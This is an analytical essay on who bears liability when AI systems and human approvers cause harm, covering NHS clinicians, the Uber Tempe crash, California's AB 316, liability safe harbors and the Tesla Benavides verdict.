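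In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) describe how a clinician could become a liability sink, meaning a person or firm held legally responsible for an outcome that others helped shape. Under guidance from England's National Health Service (NHS), a health professional must make the final decision when an AI system recommends a treatment. If the recommendation is wrong, a patient who sues the developer has to find and prove a defect in the software, which is slow and expensive. Suing the clinician for negligence is easier, and the clinician's employer can afford to pay.

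The party that gets blamed can be different from the one that pays. For example, a hospital may pay the compensation while newspapers blame the nurse. Blame doesn't directly change the share of the harm that a firm pays for, though Elish notes that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The table is based on the official investigation report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

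| Time before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Travels at about 45 mph | Looks down toward a phone that is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg, but classifies her as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a crash is imminent, but doesn't make an emergency stop | Still looking down |
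| About 1 second | Continues toward Herzberg | Looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

Uber's software left hard braking to the driver when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The software's design did not account for jaywalkers, according to Fortune (2019), and Uber told investigators that its revised version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

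Five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of test drivers in each car from two to one, as Streetsblog California's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reports. The National Transportation Safety Board found that this gave the remaining driver more to do and removed a safeguard. Uber could have checked camera footage to see whether its drivers were paying attention, but rarely did.

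The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the driver. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019, a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

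The driver therefore took most of the blame and all of the criminal punishment, while Uber compensated members of the victim's family. She was more a moral crumple zone than a liability sink, though not a perfect example. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, so she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. But it also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had done too little to prevent.

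The case offers little guidance on how a civil court would divide the cost. It was settled, so no jury had to decide. The prosecutor's decision not to charge Uber doesn't resolve the question either, because a criminal conviction requires much stronger proof than a claim for damages. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and federal law bars victims from using its reports as evidence in such claims. The driver was also watching a system rather than approving its actions one by one, so a court might treat a recorded approval differently.

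### How the cost reaches the approver

One route to compensation is a claim for professional negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, also covers professionals who use AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains what it means for medicine. Clinicians risk a finding of negligence if they don't understand an AI tool or don't properly oversee its output. They could also be negligent for failing to use a tool that works well. Medical Protection, which represents doctors, complains in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) that a clinician can therefore face a claim for either accepting or rejecting the system's advice.

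If the clinician acted reasonably in following bad advice, the negligence claim fails. The patient then has to pursue the developer, but the UK's strict liability law for products may not cover software supplied on its own, so the patient may recover nothing. The Law Commission's *Product liability* provisionally proposes extending that law to AI systems and presuming a defect in some cases that are exceptionally hard to prove. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its recommendations late that year.

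Employers can also discipline the approver, and a licensing board can suspend a nurse. Neither penalty compensates the victim. Either may make one employee more careful, but it costs the employer far less than hiring enough staff to review each action properly.

Contracts can also shift losses away from the developer in two ways. A developer's terms of service can require the user to check every output and limit what the developer owes if the user misses an error. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover another's losses. If a hospital has indemnified a developer, the hospital pays even when the patient sues the developer and wins. Developers can also indemnify hospitals, and Clyde & Co advises hospitals to obtain such indemnities. The terms depend on which side has more bargaining power.

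Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, describes three reasons to include a person in an AI system's decisions. The system may not work without one, the person may reduce risk, or the person may protect the developer from liability. A firm can have all three reasons, so a court can't infer from the approval step alone that its purpose was to avoid liability.

The approver often doesn't pay personally, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. Clyde & Co says NHS hospital trusts have a duty of care they can't delegate, so they are unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that an AI tool was defective. The deploying firm is therefore often the liability sink. Making the hospital pay is better for safety than making a nurse pay, since the hospital chooses the tool, trains the staff and sets the workload. But self-employed professionals and consumers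 have no employer to pay for them. Lawton and colleagues note that the employer's liability usually depends on finding the individual clinician at fault, which can do the clinician lasting harm even if the hospital pays.

### Does AB 316 leave a "human approved it" defense?

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which this argument had succeeded. It cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

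Technology and business groups objected that the bill might also exclude evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and who else was at fault. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) describes amendments made in September 2025 to clarify this. The final law lets defendants present evidence on all three, including the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

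A defendant can therefore still argue that a human approved the action. This is almost the opposite of the argument that AB 316 bars, because it depends on the system not having acted alone. The argument is most useful to developers. A hospital usually has to pay for its own nurse's negligence, but a developer that blames the nurse may reduce what it owes. In California, each party at fault generally pays for pain and suffering only in proportion to its share of the fault.

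The approval doesn't automatically defeat the patient's claim. The patient can argue that the developer should have foreseen that busy nurses would accept a confidently worded recommendation. The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's prohibition narrow, and the act doesn't specify how to divide responsibility between the developer and the approver. A legislature could let a defendant rely on an approval only after proving that the approver had the information, time and authority to stop the action.

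### A nurse who approves a wrong dose

Suppose an AI system recommends too much of a blood thinner for a hospital patient. The nurse's screen shows the dose but not the latest blood test, which would have revealed the danger. The nurse approves the dose after eight seconds, and the patient suffers a serious bleed.

Suppose also that 50 hospitals use the system and that it causes ten such injuries a year, each costing $500,000. The developer could add a check that holds any dose that conflicts with the latest blood test. The check would cost $1 million a year and prevent eight of the ten injuries, or $4 million of harm. All these figures are invented. The check is worth having, but adding it saves the developer money only if the developer pays for more than 25% of the harm.

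A legislature could make the hospital and the developer strictly liable even when the nurse approved the action. The patient would then be paid without proving that eight seconds was too short. If only the hospital were liable, the developer would gain nothing directly from adding the check. If only the developer were liable, it would add the check, but the hospital would have less reason to give its nurses more time. Even with joint and several liability, the law would need a way to divide the cost between them.

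*Acting with AI* proposes an interaction-based framework that would divide liability according to who actually controlled the harmful step, which courts would determine from the system's logs. Under this framework, a person who carries out an AI system's recommendation is like a professional relying on a consultant, and must question advice that looks wrong. A nurse giving a dose the system recommended can do that only with the right information. If the system presented the dose as certain and left out the facts needed to check it, more of the liability would move to the developer. If the screen showed the patient's blood test and flagged the dose as doubtful, the nurse would bear more of the fault, and the hospital would probably pay that share.

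On these facts, a court might well assign the developer more than 25%, which would make the check worth adding. A developer might try to reduce its share more cheaply by putting "verify before approving" on every screen. Courts should give such a warning little weight, because it doesn't help the nurse tell a dangerous dose from a safe one. The logs would show the eight seconds, but they might not show that the hospital contributed to the error by assigning one nurse the work of two.

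*Acting with AI* would let courts draw conclusions against a firm that controlled the logs but failed to keep them properly. It acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers should specify what a person is there to do and require a system that allows them to do it. For example, a nurse who is there to catch wrong doses needs the blood test and the power to stop the order, while one who is there to explain the treatment to the patient has different needs. Tschider proposes a statute, enforced by a regulator and by private lawsuits, that would shift liability to the "humans outside the loop" who design, test and govern AI systems.

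Such a duty would require the developer to show the blood test result beside the dose and to try the screen with nurses working at their normal speed. A regulator could enforce this before anyone was hurt. But if the developer complied and a nurse still missed the error, the patient would need another way to get compensation.

Lawton and colleagues suggest designing the system to predict the effects of several treatments instead of recommending one. The nurse's screen might show the expected bleeding risk at each dose. The nurse would then have to choose a dose rather than accept one, so it would be fairer to hold them responsible for the choice. Choosing would probably take longer than eight seconds, so the hospital would need to allow more time.

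Without a ban on indemnity clauses, a developer assigned 40% of the cost by a court could use its contract to pass that 40% back to the hospital. The developer would then have no direct reason to add the check. The ARCH Act, the model bill on catastrophic harm, would void indemnity promises made by customers. The EU's new product liability directive stops manufacturers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, but it doesn't necessarily prevent a hospital from agreeing to reimburse the manufacturer afterward.

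A ban does not help a patient who has no claim against the developer. It can also be unnecessary, because hospitals that bore the full cost of the harm would gain $4 million a year from the check and could pay the developer to add it. But in the invented example, each hospital sees only one of these injuries every five years on average, so it may not realize that the software is the common cause. The developer could combine reports from all 50 hospitals and is much more likely to notice the pattern.

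Another option is to pool the risk among those involved, as *Accidental injustice* (2024) proposes. The paper argues that clinicians would otherwise probably be found solely negligent for harm caused by software defects. A pool could pay the nurse's patient without a long dispute over the eight seconds. But if the developer contributed the same amount with or without the check, the pool would remove its reason to add it.

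A narrower ban on indemnity would void only a customer's promise to cover harm caused by defects in the developer's system. A hospital that uses the system could still agree to pay for harm caused by its own decisions, such as giving a nurse so many doses to approve that each one gets only eight seconds.

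## Offering lighter liability in return for oversight or certified safety

A developer can sometimes pass its liability to a customer by contract. A legislature can also create a safe harbor, a rule that reduces liability for firms that meet stated conditions. Whether a safe harbor favors bounded designs depends on its conditions, which could range from having a tested approval step to posting a safety plan on a website.

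### What the relief is worth

Suppose the invented payment firm can qualify by genuinely reviewing its riskiest 5% of payments. This costs $37,500 a year and reduces yearly harm from $500,000 to $260,000. The table shows what the firm would spend on review and damages under weak negligence, where it pays for 10% of the harm, and under strict liability, where it pays for all of it.

| What the firm does and gets (all figures invented) | Yearly total, weak negligence | Yearly total, strict liability |
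|---|---|---|
| No review, no relief | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Review, no relief | $63,500 | $297,500 |
| Review, full immunity | $37,500 | $37,500 |
| Review, damages capped at $100,000 a year | $63,500 | $137,500 |
| Review, presumption of reasonable care that halves successful claims | $50,500 | $297,500 |
| Review, return from strict liability to weak negligence | $63,500 | $63,500 |

Under a presumption of reasonable care, the court assumes the firm was careful unless the victim shows otherwise. The presumption has no effect under strict liability, where carelessness isn't at issue.

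Under weak negligence, only full immunity makes review worthwhile for the firm. Relief can save the firm at most the $50,000 it already pays, so it would ignore the offer if the law also required a $20,000 outside audit. Many software developers may be in this position. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* describes an "implicit liability wall" around software, because most tort liability concerns physical harm and nobody is sure what counts as reasonable care in writing code.

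Under strict liability, relief is worth far more to the firm, but the firm would review its riskiest payments even without that relief. A safe harbor would therefore mainly move losses from the firm to its victims. With full immunity, the firm would also have no reason to buy further safeguards.

So a safe harbor is most useful where liability is too weak to make firms careful but still costs them more than meeting the condition would. Even immunity can then help victims as a group. They bear $450,000 of losses without review, after the firm pays its 10%, but $260,000 with immunity and genuine review, even though none of them is compensated.

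### Ohio's cybersecurity law

Since 2018, the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* has given businesses that suffer a data breach an affirmative defense. A business escapes liability if it proves that it had and followed a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. When a framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version. The defense covers only tort claims alleging that poor security caused the breach, so a customer can still sue for breach of contract.

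There is little evidence of what the law has achieved. In Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick*, a co-sponsor of the law said several years later that he knew of no court case testing it. Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security, which publishes one of the recognized frameworks, said it was unclear how many companies were improving their security in response to such laws. The lack of cases could mean that the law discourages lawsuits, or that the defense was worth little because breach victims rarely won anyway.

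Connecticut's 2021 cybersecurity safe harbor law protects businesses only from punitive damages, after trial lawyers objected to a full defense. Victims can still recover their losses, and grossly negligent businesses get no protection. By October 2025, six states had cybersecurity safe harbors, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering Legal Protection* (2025).

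### Anti-terrorism products and medical devices

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 because companies feared ruinous lawsuits if their anti-terrorism products failed during an attack. The Department of Homeland Security examines each product and decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry. If the department approves the product, the seller's liability for a terrorist attack can't exceed that amount. If the product also passes a stricter review, the seller is presumed not liable at all, and victims can overcome that presumption only by showing that the seller deceived the department.

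Courts have barely tested this law either. MGM Resorts invoked it after the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, because a security company at the concert had the higher level of approval. MGM settled with the victims for $800 million before any court decided whether the act applied. The act requires insurance, so its cap is better for victims than plain immunity.

Federal approval of a medical device can block patients' lawsuits against its manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst while a doctor was using it to open Charles Riegel's artery. The US Supreme Court held that the FDA's premarket approval of the catheter barred Riegel's state-law claims, including negligence and strict liability. The court noted that the FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each such review. Most devices reach the market through a quicker review, which took about 20 hours on average. In 1996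 the court had ruled that this quicker review did not bar similar claims. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's requirements.

The liability shield can leave people without a remedy for a known defect. In 2009 a federal judge relied on *Riegel* to dismiss lawsuits over defibrillator wires that Medtronic had already recalled, though the company later settled many of the claims.

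Medical device makers generally need the FDA's permission for changes that affect safety, so the device a patient receives is much the same as the one the agency approved. An AI developer, however, may update its model every few weeks. Liability protection limited to the version an agency had examined would soon stop covering the model in use, while extending it to later versions would protect products that nobody had checked.

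### What AI bills ask for in return

The table sorts the main AI proposals by their condition.

| Proposal | Type of condition | Relief | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (federal, 2025) | Human oversight by a licensed professional, plus published documentation | Immunity for the developer | In committee in mid-2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Safety process: a published plan | Immunity for catastrophic harm | Not enacted by August 2026 |
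| Texas AI law (2025) | Safety process: a recognized risk framework, or finding one's own violations | Defense against the state attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813, as introduced (2025) | Safety process: private certification | Immunity | Enacted in 2026 without the immunity |
| Ohio HB 628 (2025) | Measured results, checked by a licensed private body | Presumption against liability | Sent to committee in February 2026 |

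The RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their AI systems. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) stresses that these professionals must still verify the system's output. Developers would have to publish how their models work and what the models' limits are. Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits* adds that developers would have 30 days to update this documentation after releasing a new version or finding a significant failure, and would lose their immunity for reckless conduct.

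The act assumes the professional can catch the mistakes. In the invented hospital example, a developer with immunity would pay for none of the harm if a doctor approved the doses, so it would leave out the dose check. Published documentation would not show the doctor the patient's blood test.

Illinois SB 3444 would require even less of developers. A developer would escape liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The ARCH Act would impose strict liability at similar thresholds. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that the bill has no way to enforce the safety protocol. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. In May, however, OpenAI told the state senate that it did not support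 the safe harbor, according to Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

Texas offers relief from a fairly small liability. Its AI law prohibits only a short list of harmful uses. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, according to Mondaq's *Texas Enacts Sweeping AI Law*. Lawyers also disagree about what a firm must do to qualify for a defense. DLA Piper (2025) treats following a recognized framework and discovering a violation through testing as separate defenses, while Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* reads the law as requiring both. A firm that discovers a violation through testing but doesn't follow a recognized framework therefore can't be sure it is protected.

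### How SB 813 lost its shield

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 offered the broadest relief of these proposals. Once a private body approved by the attorney general had certified an AI model or application, nobody would be liable for injuries or property damage it caused, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) pointed out that this exemption would protect a company that noticed serious safety problems in a certified system and used it anyway. It would also give companies a reason not to investigate such problems, since they could be liable only if they knew enough about them.

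In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer had been careful, which a victim could overcome with evidence. Later amendments removed the presumption too. Under the law California enacted in September 2026, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Audits are voluntary, so a firm's main reasons to get one will be to reassure customers and to have evidence to show a court.

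Ohio's HB 628 keeps a much stronger presumption. To overcome it, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence of specific misconduct, such as recklessness or hiding a known risk from the certifier, and would have to prove that the misconduct caused the injury (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). Ordinary carelessness would not be enough. In return, the bill requires each certifier's plan to include measurable outcomes, with baselines and targets. The presumption applies only to the kind of risk the certifier checked. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects the bill to affect very few lawsuits in the near term, so the presumption may not persuade many firms to pay for certification.

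### Certainty and records

Supporters of safe harbors say firms need to know what the law expects. A payment firm can't tell in advance whether a jury would expect a careful firm to review 5% of payments or 20%. If a safe harbor sets the figure, the firm can budget for it, and an insurer can check compliance during audits it already has reason to carry out.

A safe harbor can also give firms a reason to keep records that could be used against them. The hypothetical payment firm wouldn't choose to keep logs that help victims sue it, but it might if it needed those logs to prove that it qualified for lighter liability.

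Critics usually reply that courts can already treat good practice as evidence of care. Consumer Attorneys of California made this argument against SB 813, and the final law largely adopts it. This approach preserves victims' claims but offers firms less certainty.

### Certifiers paid by the firms they certify

A private certifier that wants more clients has a reason to lower its standards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "race to the bottom" and noted that Fathom, the organization sponsoring SB 813, hoped to become a certifier itself.

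The final California law lets auditors accept payment from the firms they assess, but not on terms that depend on the result. Auditors still have much of the same incentive to pass their clients. Suppose a certifier charges $20,000 a year. If it fails a client and the client moves to a more lenient competitor, the certifier loses $20,000 for each year the client would have stayed, even though its fee didn't depend on a pass.

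Changing who chooses and pays the auditor can make audits much more accurate. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool, and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment introduced these changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

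AI auditors also lack standards as clear as numerical pollution limits. Industry groups quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it had no complete set of standards. These groups oppose much AI regulation, but their objection is a good reason not to base immunity on today's audits.

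### Conditions that favor bounded designs

A duty to publish a safety plan costs a firm about the same whether its agent is autonomous or bounded. The hypothetical payment firm could truthfully state in its plan that nobody reviews its payments and still qualify for lighter liability. Following a general risk framework takes more work, but NIST's lets the firm decide whether a person approves each action. Requiring a record of human approval is no better unless someone tests the approval process.

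A requirement to catch a certain share of errors would reduce harm, but it rewards good software as much as human approval. A limit on what the agent can do favors bounded designs more directly. Aguirre's safe harbors for narrow and passive systems take this approach. Such limits can also be easy to verify. If the firm says its bank refuses any transfer above $50,000 without a clerk's approval, an inspector can tell the agent to send $60,000 to a test account and see whether the bank stops it.

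### Drafting the safe harbor

Lighter liability should depend on tested performance. For the payment firm, an outside tester could plant 100 errors among all its payments and require the sorting software and clerks together to stop at least 40. At the hypothetical combined catch rate of 48%, the firm would pass about 95% of the time. A firm whose clerks approve every payment without checking it would almost never pass. The firm should have to repeat the test after a major update, and the regulator should choose the tester.

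Relief should also end when losses show that the test missed something. Ohio's HB 628 would revoke a certifier's license if a system it had verified caused a material harm of the kind the certifier was licensed to prevent. That is too strict for an activity where some losses are unavoidable. Even with genuine review, the invented firm makes about 26 harmful payments a year. A better rule might end the firm's relief if it makes more than 38 in one year. If the losses are unrelated, a firm that keeps reviewing has about a 1% chance of exceeding that number, while a firm that stops reviewing has about a 95% chance. For catastrophes, relief should end after a serious near miss or a failed test, because waiting to count losses makes no sense.

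Victims should keep their right to compensation. Connecticut's law does this by limiting only punitive damages, and the SAFETY Act partly does it by requiring insurance up to the cap. Relief from punitive damages is worth little where courts rarely award them, but it could be worth a great deal under Weil's proposal. In the hypothetical trillion-dollar example, it would save the developer $99 million a year, while the victims of its near misses would still be paid in full. Because these punitive damages replace money that the developer could never pay after a catastrophe, the developer should get the relief only if it can show that the catastrophe has become less likely.

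The firm has the logs and the test results, so it should have to prove that it qualified for lighter liability, as under Ohio's cybersecurity law. HB 628 would put most of the burden on the victim, who can't see whether a clerk reviewed a payment or whether the developer told its certifier about a known fault.

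## Applying the whole method to driver assistance and self-driving cars

Cars offer the closest real test of these rules. Millions of people already supervise automated driving, and courts have begun to decide who pays when drivers supervise it badly. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Liability disputes mostly concern Levels 2, 3 and 4.

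| Level | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system can't cope | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, at all times | The driver, without waiting for a warning | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3 | The system, in set conditions | The driver, when the system asks | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot |
| 4 | The system, in set areas and conditions | The system, which must reach a safe stop by itself | Waymo's driverless taxis |

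A car's automation level depends on the role its maker gives the driver, not on how well the car drives, so a maker can keep a very capable car at Level 2 by telling the driver to watch the road. If liability depends on the level, the firm benefits from assigning someone to supervise, whether or not that person does it. A rule that charges less for approved payments has the same weakness.

Liability at Level 3 and above varies by country, and a driver who ignores a request to take over may still be at fault. S&P Global (2026) therefore oversimplifies when it states that the manufacturer is liable at these levels. But a manufacturer that tells drivers they may look away will find it harder to blame them for doing so.

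### Why a maker might keep the "supervised" label

Suppose that drivers of a Level 2 car mostly stop watching the road, that each car causes $600 of harm a year, and that the maker pays for 10% of it, or $60. A Level 3 version would need $200 a year of extra equipment and would cause $200 of harm a year, and the maker would have to pay for all of that harm.

Level 3 would save society $200 per car, but it would raise the maker's costs from $60 to $400. If customers would pay only $250 a year more to be allowed to look away from the road, the maker would lose $90 by offering Level 3. At that price, the maker would switch only if it had to pay for more than 25% of the harm from its Level 2 cars.

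### Mercedes-Benz gives up Drive Pilot

According to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, Mercedes-Benz was the first company to sell such a system in the United States. Road & Track reported in 2022 that Mercedes believed drivers would not be legally liable for the car's operation while the system, Drive Pilot, was on. That was a strong commitment for a carmaker, but a statement to the press doesn't bind a court, and the commitment did not cover drivers who failed to take over when asked. Drivers had 10 seconds to take over, according to EVMagz.

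Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* adds that drivers had to buy the hardware and pay $2,500 a year. Few drivers bought it, and California's records from April 2024 showed 65 equipped cars available in the state and one sold. Mercedes-Benz left the system out of its updated S-Class in 2026. It offers a Level 2 system instead, which works on city streets as well as highways but requires the driver to watch the road.

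The change is consistent with an incentive to avoid liability, but other explanations are possible. Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that it had reconsidered the value to customers and the difficulty of certifying a Level 3 car state by state. S&P Global puts the price of early Level 3 systems at €6,000–7,000 and reports similar retreats by other makers. BMW's research chief said demand was too low to make a profit, and Stellantis shelved its system because of cost, testing and weak interest.

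Sensor cost probably explains less of Mercedes-Benz's decision than it first appears to. According to WardsAuto, the new Level 2 system still has lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Level 3 would mainly require backup steering, brakes and power. The company also seems willing to accept some liability, since it is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and testing a driverless taxi in Abu Dhabi.

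Liability may have contributed to the weak demand for Drive Pilot. A maker that is liable for crashes has a reason to limit the system to slow traffic in good weather, and few people will pay thousands of dollars for that. But the evidence doesn't show that liability was the main reason Drive Pilot failed.

### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's system can handle most of a trip, but TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) stresses that the driver is still responsible at all times. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Tesla added "Supervised" to the system's name after California regulators alleged that the company had misled buyers about the software's abilities.

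The label may simply be accurate. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, acknowledged in April 2026 that millions of cars built from early 2019 to early 2023 lack the hardware to drive unsupervised. Federal regulators are also investigating cases in which Tesla's system ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Making these cars Level 3 today would be reckless under any liability rule.

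Tesla's data can't show whether its newer cars still need a driver. Tesla's *Article 39* reports nearly 2 billion miles of supervised driving in 2025, with 74–84% fewer emergency braking activations than in Teslas that people drove themselves. Those figures measure the car and the driver together, and people may turn the system on where driving is easier.

Tesla's advertising is better evidence that the company benefits from the Level 2 label. In July 2026 it posted a video of a 93-year-old customer who no longer had to wait for someone to drive her. *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in September Musk shared a video of a 98-year-old who admitted not watching the road. Such videos may lead customers to buy the car for the freedom of Level 3, while Tesla keeps the legal position of Level 2.

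### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's older, simpler Level 2 system, turned on. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

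The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes evidence that could support either side. McGee admitted that watching for stop signs was his job, and both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But the car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, and it did not sound a warning or brake. The sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had turned off the automatic brakes.

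Tesla also had records showing that McGee was a poor supervisor. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this but didn't significantly restrict his use. Tesla wrote in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but it didn't prevent him from using the feature on a two-lane country road.

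In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million of the losses, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled, according to *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal (2026)).

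Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which an insurers' trade association joined, argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety technology without adding three more: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. It adds that these features were not standard in 2019 and that makers will drop useful technology if juries demand them.

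The objection has some force for the third feature, because a car that brakes for objects beside the road may cause a crash behind it. It is weaker for the other two, because since 2017 General Motors had sold a Cadillac with a hands-free system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to monitor the driver.

Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. A Florida bill to limit makers' liability for driving systems died in March but could return. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with no update since July.

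### Does the verdict make nominal supervision more expensive?

The appeal will determine how much of the harm in this case Tesla pays for. The invented maker will switch to Level 3 only if it has to pay for more than 25% of all harm. The last column shows what fraction of the harm would have to lead to the same result for the maker to reach that threshold, if it paid nothing for the rest.

| Result of the appeal | Tesla pays | Share of the $129 million | Fraction of harm needed (invented maker) |
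|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $243 million | 188% | 13% |
| Punitive damages cut to three times compensation | $170 million | 132% | 19% |
| No punitive damages | $43 million | 33% | 76% |
| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | 0% | Never enough |

Few cases get this far because courts often dismiss crash suits against Tesla or the company settles them, as Fortune (2025) noted before the trial. Tesla has kept settling since. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company settled a suit over a driver who died when his Model S hit a parked fire truck. The judge in that case had found the name "Autopilot" itself "plausibly misleading".

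The verdict has probably raised the price of these settlements, because victims can now threaten a trial that might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. Most settlements are confidential, so outsiders can't measure the change. One verdict of this size each year would cost about 12 cents a mile over the 2 billion miles Tesla reported for 2025.

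A maker could reduce that cost without moving to Level 3 by advertising the system honestly and locking out drivers who ignore it. The case therefore raises a maker's costs more when driver supervision is nominal than when it works.

The pressure is weaker when nobody gets hurt. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court undid a class action by customers who said Tesla had misled them about its cars' self-driving abilities, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. Customers who lost only the price of a feature may find it too expensive to sue alone.

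### British and German law

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles who is responsible before a car goes on sale. The government must first authorize the car as able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the maker, then answers to regulators for how the car drives. It must have good financial standing, which reduces the risk that it can't pay.

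The person in the driver's seat, the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, for example if it speeds. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and for the driving once the time allowed for a handover has passed. Under a separate 2018 law, the car's insurer compensates victims of a self-driving crash and can then try to recover the money from the maker. The government has been aiming to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

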